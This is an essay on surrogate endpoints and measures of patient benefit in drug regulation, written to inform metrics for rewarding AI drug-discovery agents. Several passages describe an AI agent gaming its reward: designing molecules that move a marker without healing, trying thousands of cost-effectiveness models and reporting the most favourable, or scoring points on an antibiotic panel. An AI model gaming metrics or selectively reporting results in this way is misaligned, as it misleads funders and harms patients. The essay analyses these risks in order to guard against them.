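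The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter standard in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). If $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment a patient received, his main criterion is

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S).$$

Once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment they took should not improve the prediction of their outcome. All of the drug's effect has to pass through the surrogate, so $\gamma$ has to be zero. The heart drugs fail this test badly. Patients on them had fewer extra heartbeats, so fewer should have died if the surrogate had carried the whole effect.

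Prentice's criterion is hard to use in practice. It requires that treatment have no remaining effect on the true outcome after adjusting for the surrogate, but a trial that finds no such effect may be too small to detect one. Checking the criterion also requires data on the true outcome, and once those data exist, nobody needs a surrogate to evaluate that drug.

Statisticians therefore compare many trials. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival (or another clinical endpoint) on the other. If the points lie close to a line, a drug's effect on the surrogate in a new trial should predict its effect on survival. The correlation between the two effects, called the trial-level correlation, is a version of predictive validity in which the units are drugs rather than patients.

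*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) describes the cut-offs for this correlation used by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses new drugs. IQWiG considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70. It treats anything else as uncertain.

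The cut-offs are stricter than they look because they apply to the ends of the interval. If each trial counts as one equally weighted point, a surrogate with 20 trials would need an observed correlation of about 0.94 to pass, and a correlation below about 0.37 to fail. With 50 trials, it would still need 0.91 to pass. Few diseases have had enough trials, so most surrogates will fall in the uncertain range. IQWiG can still accept a drug based on one of these if the drug's effect on the surrogate is so large that the line predicts some benefit even after allowing for the scatter around it.

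Van de Weerdt and colleagues add that researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment. In prostate cancer, for example, the time until the cancer spreads predicts survival in men whose disease is still confined to the prostate, but a meta-analysis of 143 trials in advanced disease found no validated surrogate for survival or quality of life. Drug class matters because drugs that work in the same way tend to share side effects, and therefore to have a similar $\gamma$.

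### The record in cancer

More than 80% of accelerated approvals from 2010 to 2020 were for cancer drugs. Their trials mostly used two surrogates, response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies). Companies can also use either measure to win regular approval, which doesn't require a confirmatory trial.

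In *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024) looked for evidence that patients lived longer after each of 392 US cancer drug approvals between 2006 and early 2023.

| Evidence on survival | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved because patients lived longer | 87 | 22% |
| Approved on a surrogate, later shown to extend life | 38 | 10% |
| Approved on a surrogate, tested, not yet shown to extend life | 109 | 28% |
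| Approved on a surrogate, never tested for survival | 130 | 33% |
| Withdrawn | 28 | 7% |

About a third of the approvals (125 of 392) had evidence of longer survival at any point. This count was generous because a single positive trial was enough, even if others were negative. If the 130 untested approvals did as well as the tested ones, another 34 would extend life, bringing the total to about 41%.

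A drug can help patients even if its approval is among the 109 without a demonstrated benefit. A trial planned around tumour growth may be too small to detect a difference in deaths, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival. Survival results can also overstate a drug's benefit. Van de Weerdt and colleagues looked at trials that gave a class of prostate cancer drugs earlier than usual. In the seven trials with exact figures, between 14% and 71% of the comparison group had never received any drug of that class by the time of publication, although these drugs were already known to prolong life in later disease. Some of those men may not have needed one yet, but withholding the drugs from the others would have exaggerated the benefit of giving them early.

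Accelerated approvals are a fairer test of surrogates, because a confirmatory trial is supposed to follow. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 of them with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions lacked such evidence. Ten had left the market, and seven were awaiting a decision.

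Nivolumab won accelerated approval for liver cancer after tumours shrank in 14% of patients in an early trial. But a later trial did not show that it worked better than sorafenib, an older drug, and the company withdrew that use (Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*).

Trials of everolimus, a drug for tumours of hormone-producing cells, suggest how measuring a surrogate endpoint can mislead. Progression-free survival, the surrogate, improved, but overall survival did not. Researchers had lost track of 35% of the patients on everolimus before their cancer grew, compared with 20% of the other patients. If side effects drove the sickest patients out, those who remained would have made the drug look better than it was. A developer could therefore improve results on this surrogate through careless follow-up.

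### What early access gained and cost

Surrogates also let patients have good drugs sooner, a benefit that failure rates don't measure. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated both for Medicare. They examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. For each use, they counted the patients treated before the FDA converted the approval to a regular one or withdrew it, and applied the survival results of the best available trial.

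About 179,000 people got early access and gained a total of 76,164 years of life, or roughly five months each. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, about $263,000 per year of life gained. American cost-effectiveness thresholds usually run from $100,000 to $150,000. At $150,000 per year of life, the same money could have bought about 134,000 years elsewhere.

Three of the 90 uses produced 68% of the gain, including nivolumab for melanoma, though the drug failed in liver cancer. Each year of life gained cost about $26,000 across all melanoma uses and $4.5 million for early access to breast cancer drugs. Four of the 90 uses appear to have shortened lives.

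The estimate assumes no benefit where survival data don't exist, so the true gain may be somewhat larger. It also leaves out quality of life, which could raise or lower the result. But the average doesn't show that more than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit.

### The case for surrogates

HIV is the clearest success, although the first surrogate used for it was disappointing. Early trials judged drugs by patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, people who started zidovudine immediately kept higher CD4 counts than people who waited until they became ill, but after three years 92% of the first group were alive, compared with 94% of the second.

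Researchers then learned to measure the amount of HIV in the blood. In the mid-1990s the FDA approved several drugs largely on laboratory measures such as this, and doctors combined them. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997, mostly because of the combinations. Many people would have died if the FDA had waited for survival trials of every drug. The amount of virus is a good surrogate because the virus causes the disease, so suppressing it for years removes the cause. Naci and colleagues name a comparable success in cancer, imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia.

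Surrogates can also affect which drugs companies try to develop. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. If a treatment for advanced cancer takes eight years to reach the market, the company has 12 years of protected sales. If a treatment for early-stage cancer takes 16 years, because patients live longer and survival trials therefore take longer, the company has only four.

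*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that companies invested less in cancers whose patients live longer, and that publicly funded research showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Blood cancers, for which regulators had long accepted surrogates, attracted more research than patients' survival times would otherwise suggest. The paper estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits before drugs could be sold. That figure assumes that the missing research would have been about as productive as the research that took place, which nobody can check. The basic argument that long waits discourage research is still strong, and an agent rewarded only for survival results would likewise have good reason to avoid prevention and early-stage disease.

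Whether early approval is worth it depends on how often the surrogate is right and on how long the mistakes stay on sale. Suppose a drug that works gives each patient $b$ QALYs a year, a drug that doesn't work costs each patient $h$ in side effects, and confirmatory trials take $t_1$ years for the successes and $t_2$ for the failures. If the chance of success is $p$, early approval improves health on average when

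$$p > \frac{h\,t_2}{b\,t_1 + h\,t_2}.$$

With $b = 0.10$, $h = 0.05$ and equal waiting times, the threshold is 33%, and the 43% success rate in Liu's count exceeds it. But Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer uses without a survival benefit took an average of 36.4 months to be converted or withdrawn, compared with 16.3 months for the others. With those times, the threshold rises to 53%, which is above Liu's 43%. The values of $b$ and $h$ are only illustrative, and the formula ignores the price of the drugs, but it shows that resolving failures quickly can matter as much as choosing a better surrogate.

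### Ivonescimab: a surrogate result that wasn't enough

On 15 November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab as a treatment for a form of lung cancer. Summit Therapeutics licensed the antibody from the Chinese company Akeso. The antibody blocks both a protein that tumours use to hold off the immune system and VEGF, which helps them grow blood vessels. *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab* (Leighl, 2026) gives the results of the main trial, in which 438 patients received chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or a placebo. A hazard ratio below 1 favours ivonescimab.

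| | Ivonescimab | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression or death | 6.8 months | 4.4 months | 0.52 (0.41–0.66) |
| Median survival, planned analysis | 16.8 months | 14.0 months | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |
| Survival, later analysis | | | 0.76 (0.61–0.95) |

Ivonescimab clearly slowed progression, but the planned survival analysis narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the FDA decided slower progression alone did not "support a positive benefit-risk profile". Leighl points out that earlier VEGF drugs had slowed progression in lung and other cancers without extending life. That record probably made the FDA more cautious, which is an example of validating a surrogate by drug class. Severe side effects were also more common with ivonescimab (51%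 of patients, against 44%).

The later analysis followed Western patients for a median of 23 months instead of nine, and the confidence interval for its hazard ratio excludes 1. Leighl, an investigator in the trial, thinks the survival benefit is real. She may be right, since the hazard ratio hardly changed as more deaths accumulated. But the company's planned analysis had already failed, and running another analysis after a failure gives an ineffective drug another chance to pass. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026) said the FDA had told the company beforehand that it would need to show a significant survival benefit.

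If ivonescimab does add nearly three months of life, patients will lose some of that time because of the FDA's decision. The trial's design would be partly responsible, since it allowed too little follow-up to settle the outcome the regulator cared about. An AI agent rewarded for progression-free survival would have received its full reward and had no reason to propose a longer trial.

Gardner (2026), in *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit*, reports that ivonescimab extended life in another trial, against Keytruda, the leading immune drug for lung cancer. Two weeks after the rejection, Summit announced that in a further trial against Keytruda, with 603 patients on chemotherapy, ivonescimab had delayed progression from 6.4 months to 10.4. The survival difference in that trial was not yet significant, as Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four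 months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026) notes. Patients in both trials had a different type of lung cancer or were at a different stage of treatment from those in the rejected use, so the results make a survival benefit in that use more plausible but don't establish it.

### Rentosertib: an AI-discovered drug and a breathing test

Rentosertib, the Insilico drug for which AI proposed both the target and the molecule, will also depend on a surrogate. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years. The surrogate is forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as scarring spreads.

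The evidence so far comes from a phase 2a trial of 71 people in China, who took a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that lung capacity rose an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell 20.3 mL in the placebo group. Lung capacity normally only declines in this disease, so a rise would be remarkable.

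These results are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. The difference between the groups is 119 mL, with an interval, calculated from those two, of roughly −10 to 250 mL, which just includes zero. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three, which probably exaggerates the effect. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients could keep taking their usual medicines. With only about 18 people in each group, chance differences in those medicines could have affected the comparison. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and rentosertib passed that test.

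The quality-of-life results were less clear. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes them as "largely inconclusive", although coughing improved in the 60 mg group. Coughing can interrupt the breathing test, so a drug that eased it might raise the reading without slowing the scarring. Patients would welcome less coughing, but the higher reading would overstate the drug's benefit.

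The phase 3 trial fixes most of these weaknesses. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial's first dose in September. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare the drug with placebo over 52 weeks. The main endpoint is still the yearly loss of lung capacity, but the trial will also record the time until a patient's disease first gets worse.

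Lung capacity is one of the better surrogates, because losing it is a large part of the disease's harm to patients, and regulators have accepted it for earlier drugs. Nintedanib roughly halved the yearly loss in two trials published in 2014, but the reduction in deaths could have been due to chance. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK, which no approved drug for this disease does, so there are no earlier trials of its class to show whether slowing the loss of capacity prolongs life. Success in phase 3 would be a large step for AI drug discovery. It would show that the drug preserves breathing capacity for a year, but a claim that it saves lives would need more evidence.

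### What an agent could do to a validated surrogate

Researchers validate a surrogate on drugs that already exist, most of which changed it by acting on the disease. An agent rewarded for changing the surrogate may find other ways to do so. For example, the level of a protein in the blood depends on how fast diseased tissue releases it and how fast the kidneys remove it. An agent told to lower the level could design a molecule that speeds up removal without making the tissue any healthier.

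A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a drug's effect on the marker is $D + N$, where $D$ comes from acting on the disease and $N$ comes from everything else, and only $D$ helps patients. Let $D$ vary between drugs with a standard deviation of 1. If $N$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 among older drugs, the trial-level correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}} = 0.96.$$

With enough trials, this marker would pass IQWiG's test. Now suppose the agent's molecules act through the other routes much more, so that the standard deviation of $N$ is 2. The correlation falls to 0.45, well below the level at which IQWiG considers a marker invalid. If a drug improves the marker by three units, the expected benefit is about 2.8 units for an older drug and 0.6 units for one of the agent's molecules.

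This is an inference from how search works, which combines the extremal and causal forms of Goodhart's law. Nobody has yet compared surrogates in trials of agent-designed and older drugs. The closest evidence comes from drugs that people designed to change a marker. Torcetrapib raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, by 72% in a trial of about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported 93 deaths among those who took the drug and 59 among those who did not. The drug also raised blood pressure.

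Designing drugs to improve a marker sometimes works. Several drugs designed to lower LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, prevent heart attacks, and genetic studies indicate that LDL helps cause them. The approach is probably riskiest when the marker accompanies a disease without causing it. Even with a causal marker, an AI agent could find a molecule that improves the marker but has a harmful side effect the marker doesn't reflect.

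As with computed scores, a second marker kept out of the reward can help expose a shortcut. This marker should reflect a different consequence of the same disease, and preferably the body should produce and remove it by a different route.

### Conditions for rewarding a surrogate

Anyone who uses a surrogate as a success metric should first ask for trial-level evidence that it predicts clinical benefit for the same class of drug at the same stage of disease. For a drug with a new mechanism, such as rentosertib, this evidence cannot exist yet. Refusing all credit for surrogate results would push agents back towards familiar targets. A reasonable compromise is to treat a positive surrogate result as grounds for funding the next trial and to give only a small part of the reward for it.

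The confirmatory trial should already be enrolling patients when the agent or company receives that credit. Once a drug is on sale, people have little reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Jamal and colleagues report that the maker of infigratinib, a bile-duct cancer drug with accelerated approval, withdrew it because the company could not enrol enough patients in its confirmatory trials. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval. The trial also needs to measure something that patients experience. The FDA converted 51 of the uses in Naci and colleagues' sample to regular approval, but 26 of those conversions relied on surrogates alone and so had the same weakness as the original approvals.

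Finally, the agent's operator should lose the credit if the confirmatory trial fails or produces no result by an agreed date. Without a deadline, the operator would keep the credit for as long as the trial was delayed. Medicare spent an extra $2.9 billion on early access to uses that companies later withdrew, and ten of the 15 accelerated approvals for digestive cancers that Jamal's team followed were still unresolved. An independent group should hold the trial data and set the deadline before the first patient enrols, because a developer who expects bad news has a reason to ask for more time.

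## Measuring and paying for benefit to patients

A confirmatory trial can show that a drug helps patients without showing that it helps more than existing treatment. Some health systems measure this added benefit, and a few have tried to base payment on it. Their methods reflect benefit to patients much better than a laboratory score does, but they are slow and expensive, and companies have found ways to influence them too.

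### Added-benefit ratings

When a company launches a new drug in Germany, IQWiG reviews its evidence, and the Federal Joint Committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers then has up to three months to grade the drug's added benefit. The grades run from major to no proven added benefit, and the committee can find that the drug is worse than the older treatment. The grade affects price negotiations but not whether insurers cover the drug, according to EFSPI's *Biometrical Issues in the Framework of Benefit Assessment* (2014), slides from a federation of industry statisticians.

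IQWiG set numerical thresholds for these grades in 2011 and had applied them to 1,747 outcomes by the end of 2022 (IQWiG, 2024). The thresholds apply to the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome on the new drug divided by the risk on the comparator. For a drug to earn a grade, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its relative risk must fall below that grade's figure in the table.

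| Outcome | Minor | Considerable | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Serious symptoms or side effects, quality of life | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Milder symptoms or side effects | 0.90 | 0.80 | Not available |

A trial's result can depend more on the comparator than on the drug. Suppose 27% of patients on a new drug still have severe symptoms, and the company can run one trial with 1,000 patients in each group.

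| Comparator | Severe symptoms on the comparator | Relative risk (upper end of interval) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50% | 0.54 (0.61) | Major |
| An older drug | 35% | 0.77 (0.88) | Considerable |
| The best existing drug | 28% | 0.96 (1.11) | None proven |

German companies can't pick the first row, because the committee names the comparator. But they design their trials years before the assessment, often to satisfy the FDA, which accepts placebo as a comparator. They can also test against the right drug at too low a dose, or seek approval only for patients who have no good alternative, so that the official comparator is weak. The committee sometimes divides patients into groups with different comparators, and a drug may get a high grade in one group and none in the others. An agent rewarded for its best grade would look for the smallest group with the worst existing care. Weighting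 each grade by the number of patients it covers would remove most of that incentive.

The grade also depends on the size of the trial. If a drug cuts deaths from 30% to 24%, a trial with 400 patients per group would typically fail to prove a benefit, while one with 500 would lead to a minor grade, one with 1,000 to a considerable grade, and one with 7,000 to a major grade. Running a bigger trial is a legitimate way to get a higher grade, since it gives better evidence. But the grade mixes how much a drug helps with how certain that benefit is, so two drugs with the same grade may differ greatly in the health they produce.

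France relies more on judgement. Its health authority, HAS, gives each drug two ratings. It bases the first, for clinical benefit, partly on how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. This rating determines whether the public insurer pays 65%, 30%, 15% or none of the price (Cochat, 2025). The second rates added value over existing treatments on five levels, from major improvement to none. According to HAS's *Basis of a recommendation*, a drug with no added value can join the reimbursement list only if it saves money.

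HAS's *Transparency Committee doctrine* (2020) lists what the committee weighs for the second rating, including the comparator, the outcome measured, the size of the effect, quality of life and medical need. A committee's judgement is harder for an agent to optimise for than a published threshold, but it is also harder for outsiders to check. OHE's *Around The World in HTAs* explains that a separate pricing committee and other bodies negotiate the price with the manufacturer. Because HAS doesn't negotiate the price, the people who rate the drug have less reason to mark it down to save money.

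Either country can produce a rating within months of a drug's launch. The trial against the best existing treatment costs more, and the company has to start it years earlier. Joint European assessments of clinical evidence began in 2025 (IQWiG, *General Methods*, 2025) and may lead countries to ask for more of the same comparisons.

### QALYs gained

Ratings put drugs in categories, while QALYs let an assessor add up benefits across diseases. The quality weights usually come from surveys. If people say they would give up two of their next ten years to be rid of a condition, a year lived with it gets a weight of 0.8.

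Suppose a patient would live four years at a quality of 0.6 without a new drug, or 2.4 QALYs. With the drug she lives five years at 0.7, or 3.5 QALYs, and side effects reduce that by 0.1. The gain is 3.5 − 0.1 − 2.4, or one QALY. If the drug adds $45,000 to the cost of her care, it costs $45,000 per QALY.

Trials rarely last long enough to supply all of these numbers, so analysts model the remaining years. Their assumptions can affect the result more than the trial data do. For example, if a two-year course of treatment costs $12,000 and raises quality of life by 0.1 while patients take it, it gains 0.2 QALYs at $60,000 each. If the analyst assumes that the improvement lasts another three years after treatment stops, which a two-year trial can't test, the gain becomes 0.5 QALYs and the cost falls to $24,000 each.

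The company usually pays for at least one such model, and the models it pays for tend to favour its drug. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared 2,437 industry-sponsored analyses with 5,755 others. Among analyses where the treatment was more effective but more expensive, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in those sponsored by industry, after adjustment for the disease and the study's design. If the costs were the same, the QALY gains estimated in sponsored analyses would be about 50% larger.

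Some of the gap could be innocent, since companies may commission analyses mainly for their better drugs or leave disappointing ones unpublished. But Xie and Zhou found the bias in studies that relied on models and no significant difference in studies that calculated costs and effects directly from trial patients, which suggests that the choice of assumptions matters. This evidence is limited because only about a tenth of the analyses were of the second kind. Checking a model's formal quality doesn't solve the problem, since industry's studies scored highly more often and the bias was also present among the better-scoring studies.

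Reviews of single diseases show a similar pattern. In *Reviewing the quality, health benefit and value for money of chemotherapy*, which covers advanced breast cancer, the treatment was judged worth its cost in 14 of 25 industry-sponsored results, compared with one of 23 others. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored analysis favoured the sponsor's own statin, even against competing statins, although rival drugs can't all be better value than each other for the same patients.

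An AI agent could make this worse by trying thousands of defensible models overnight and reporting the most favourable one. The best protection is for an outside group to build the model from the raw trial data. Britain's NICE already uses academic groups for some of this work. In France, HAS requires an economic evaluation only when a company claims high added value and the drug would significantly affect health spending, which limits the expense. But an independent group's assumptions can still be wrong. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, an opinion paper, argues that claims about lifetime QALYs are products of their assumptions, whoever pays for them.

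Disability advocates object to the QALY itself. Suppose one drug gives ten more years of life to 1,000 people with a disability, and each of those years is weighted at 0.5. Another drug gives ten more years to 1,000 people in full health. The first produces 5,000 QALYs and the second 10,000, so an agent rewarded in QALYs would work on the second. Critics say this treats disabled people's lives as worth less. American law bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

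Defenders reply that the weights also favour treating disability, because raising someone's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.8 earns credit that treating a healthy person can't. This is true but doesn't answer the objection about extending life. Counting every added year as a full year, whoever lives it, answers that objection more directly. The two drugs then score the same, but a drug that also improves the quality of the added years gets no credit for the improvement.

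People also disagree about who should set the weights. People with a disability often rate life with it higher than the public does. Using their ratings would raise the value of keeping them alive and lower the value of treating the disability. No single set of weights places a high value on both, so anyone who rewards an agent in QALYs should calculate the total with each group's ratings and look closely at any project whose ranking changes.

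### The Health Impact Fund

In *The Health Impact Fund* (2008), the economist Aidan Hollis and the philosopher Thomas Pogge propose letting companies register new medicines and earn rewards based on each medicine's effect on health worldwide. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the company would sell the medicine at no more than the lowest feasible cost of making and distributing it, and after ten years would let others copy it free of charge.

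Governments would fix the size of the annual pool $P$ in advance. If medicine $i$ produced $h_i$ QALYs that year, its maker would receive

$$P \times \frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j}.$$

Pogge told Poplin that $6 billion a year is a reasonable minimum, because assessing health impact would use up too much of a smaller pool. If all registered medicines together produced 10 million QALYs, each QALY would earn $600, and a medicine that produced one million of them would earn $600 million.

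A company can't increase this reward by dividing a disease into smaller ones, and it would earn nothing from a drug that nobody takes or that works no better than what patients would otherwise have had. But at $600 per QALY, a drug that gives 500 people with a rare disease one QALY each would earn only $300,000 a year. Companies would also keep their most profitable drugs out of the Fund, because rich countries pay far more than $600 for a QALY.

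The main criticism is that nobody can reliably say how much a medicine improved health. The assessor has to compare patients' actual health with an estimate of what it would have been without the medicine, and better diagnosis, cleaner water or a new clinic could also raise the measured gain. If two drugs in a combination treatment save 100,000 QALYs together and neither works alone, each company can claim all 100,000, because removing its drug would lose the whole benefit. The claims then add up to twice the real gain. The Fund would need a rule for dividing the credit, and any rule would be partly arbitrary.

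Companies would also have a reason to inflate their figures, perhaps with the help of local officials. The Fund's supporters answer that every false QALY takes money from the other companies, which would then watch for fraud. That would help, but the losses would be spread across those companies. If the company with one million QALYs claimed 1.5 million, it would gain about $257 million, while nine equal rivals would lose about $29 million each. The rivals would also have less access to the data than the company itself. An independent auditor would have to do most of the checking, ideally by having some medicines introduced at different times in randomly chosen districts.

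The full Fund doesn't exist yet. Health Impact Fund (2021) proposed a pilot in which companies would compete for a share of a reward over a fixed period, such as three years. ASAP, an academics' group that Pogge leads, describes a plan for an African version in *Global Health*. A pilot could test whether assessors agree on the health gained, but three years is too short to show whether the Fund would change which drugs companies develop.

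### The UK multiple sclerosis scheme

Britain has tried to pay for drugs according to their results in patients. In January 2002 NICE decided that four drugs for multiple sclerosis, three versions of interferon beta and glatiramer acetate, cost too much for their benefit. Trials had shown fewer relapses over two or three years, but the disease disables people over decades. After protests from patients, doctors and manufacturers, the Department of Health agreed to supply the drugs and monitor about 5,000 patients for ten years.

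Under the price rule described in *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009), the drugs were to cost no more than £36,000 per QALY. Every two years, analysts would compare patients' disability with the expected course of the disease, and the price would change if the drugs had missed their target by more than an agreed margin (20%, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK Department of Health's 'money back' deal for MS drugs questioned*). In principle this is an excellent metric, because it tracks ordinary patients for years and makes the manufacturer bear some of the cost of failure.

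The scheme had no untreated control group. Many patients and doctors would have refused a trial in which some people went untreated, and the companies wouldn't accept one that compared their drugs with each other. The analysts instead used records of untreated Canadians from earlier decades. Sudlow and Counsell (2003), in *Problems with UK government's risk sharing scheme for assessing drugs*, had argued that the money would be better spent on independent research.

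The first two-year results appeared in December 2009, more than seven years after the scheme began. Boggild, Palace and colleagues (2009) reported in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* that treated patients had deteriorated faster than the untreated comparison group. Their "deviation score" was 113%, where 0% would mean that the drugs met expectations and 100% that they had no effect. But other reasonable methods gave scores from −72%, much better than expected, to 156%. One problem was that the comparison records had been smoothed so that disability never improved, while real patients' disability scores often fell as well as rose.

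The scheme's committee decided it was too early to change prices. *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, by Straight Statistics, a group that campaigned against the misuse of statistics, calls this a breach of the scheme's whole purpose. It cites an estimate that the scheme cost £50 million a year, or possibly twice that.

The analysts then replaced the comparison group with 978 patients from British Columbia and added a second statistical model. *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (Palace, Duddy and colleagues, 2018) gives the later results. The table covers patients with relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, the group on which prices depended.

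| Follow-up | Slowing of disability (new model / original model) | Slowing of the loss in quality of life (new / original) |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 40% / 24% | 43% / 42% |
| Ten years | 31% / 14% | 24% / 31% |

The original two-year analysis had found that similar patients were doing worse than if they had taken nothing. When the team recalculated the result with the new comparison group and the new model, disability had progressed 58% more slowly than expected.

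The new comparison group is probably the better one. It allowed for improvement, it accurately predicted the course of untreated patients in Wales, and the two-year effect it implied was close to the effect in randomised trials. But the analysts made the change after seeing a result that should have led to a price cut, and people who wanted the drugs to succeed had a say in running the scheme. A reader can't tell whether the analysts would also have replaced the first comparison group if it had made the drugs look too good.

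NICE reviewed the drugs again after the scheme ended. In its *Committee discussion*, NICE accepts that they slow the disease but that the effect fades, and it assumes the effect halves after ten years. It published only a pooled figure for all the drugs because the companies said the results for each one were confidential. Patients and taxpayers, who had supported a ten-year study, therefore still couldn't see how the individual drugs compared.

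### Who should hold the data

The University of Sheffield collected the scheme's early data. When the contract came up for renewal, Pickin and colleagues chose not to apply because they were unhappy with the terms for data access and publication. A commercial research company took over the work, and the MS Trust, a patient charity, owned the data. According to Straight Statistics, the Trust had campaigned for the NHS to fund these drugs. The local health bodies that paid for the drugs had no seat on the scientific advisory group.

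The scheme did have safeguards. The companies could observe the advisory group's meetings but did not collect or analyse the data, and they split the central costs equally with the government. Even so, Palace and colleagues reported in 2018 that the parties were still discussing who would store the data and who could authorise its use. They should have settled this in 2002, when nobody knew whom the results would favour.

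The health economist Christopher McCabe, who had criticised the scheme, drew three lessons from it in *What lessons can we learn from this?* The assessors should be independent of anyone with an interest in the result, the assessment should follow quickly, and it should use simple, routinely collected data where possible. The first lesson excludes the buyer as well as the seller, since a health service saves money if a drug appears to fail. For an AI programme, this suggests using a university or public statistics office, which would hold the raw data from the first patient onward under a contract that names the comparison group, sets the date of each price decision and guarantees publication. If the comparison group proves faulty, people who haven't seen the treated patients' results should choose the new one.

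### The antibiotic subscription

Paying for health benefits patient by patient works badly for new antibiotics. Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve, because bacteria become resistant faster when it is widely used. A company paid per dose earns little if doctors do this, so it has a reason to encourage wider use. The drug's main benefit may also be that it is available when others fail, which a count of treated patients doesn't measure.

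In 2022 the NHS in England began paying a fixed annual fee for two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, regardless of how much hospitals used. Each contract was worth up to about £10 million a year. If the NHS can gain a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, an antibiotic has to provide 500 QALYs a year to justify a £10 million fee. NICE tried to estimate the QALYs for both drugs, including the value of having them in reserve, but this took extensive modelling and the results were very uncertain.

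In the later UK-wide scheme, a panel instead scores each antibiotic on how well it meets an unmet clinical need, its pharmacological advantages, and its benefits to the health system. The total determines the drug's payment band, and the bands for England run from £5 million to £20 million a year. Scoring is much quicker than estimating QALYs, and the company gains nothing from overselling the drug.

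This score is also a proxy, and an AI agent could design a molecule that earns points without helping patients. For example, the molecule might kill a priority bacterium in a dish but reach too low a concentration in infected lungs to cure pneumonia. So specialists with no tie to the company should score the drug on results in patients where these exist. The buyer should also rescore it as resistance develops, using resistance data from a national laboratory. Long contracts give companies the certainty they need to invest, but they also make early scoring mistakes expensive.

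### The five measures for an AI programme

| Measure | When the first answer arrives | A cheap way to inflate it | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added-benefit rating | Months after launch | A weak comparator or a narrow patient group | An assessor who names the comparator |
| QALYs gained | At launch if modelled, years later if measured | Optimistic assumptions about later years | Independent modellers with the raw trial data |
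| Health Impact Fund | Yearly after launch | Credit for other improvements in care | Audits and comparison districts |
| Outcome contract | Two years or more after treatment starts | A new comparison group or a delayed review | An independent data holder |
| Antibiotic subscription | When the contract is awarded | A molecule designed to score points | Specialist scoring and resistance data |

All five are harder to game cheaply than a count of approvals. A follow-on drug that adds no benefit would count as a full approval, but it should get no credit from a sound German assessment and little from the Health Impact Fund. Inflating these measures usually means running a misleading trial or influencing an assessor, which costs more than generating another molecule and leaves more evidence.

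None of these measures is available in time to train an agent, but a funder could use one to determine a delayed payment to the company that ran the agent. The assessor would then have to remain independent of that company until the payment is made, and someone would have to set aside money for the assessment.

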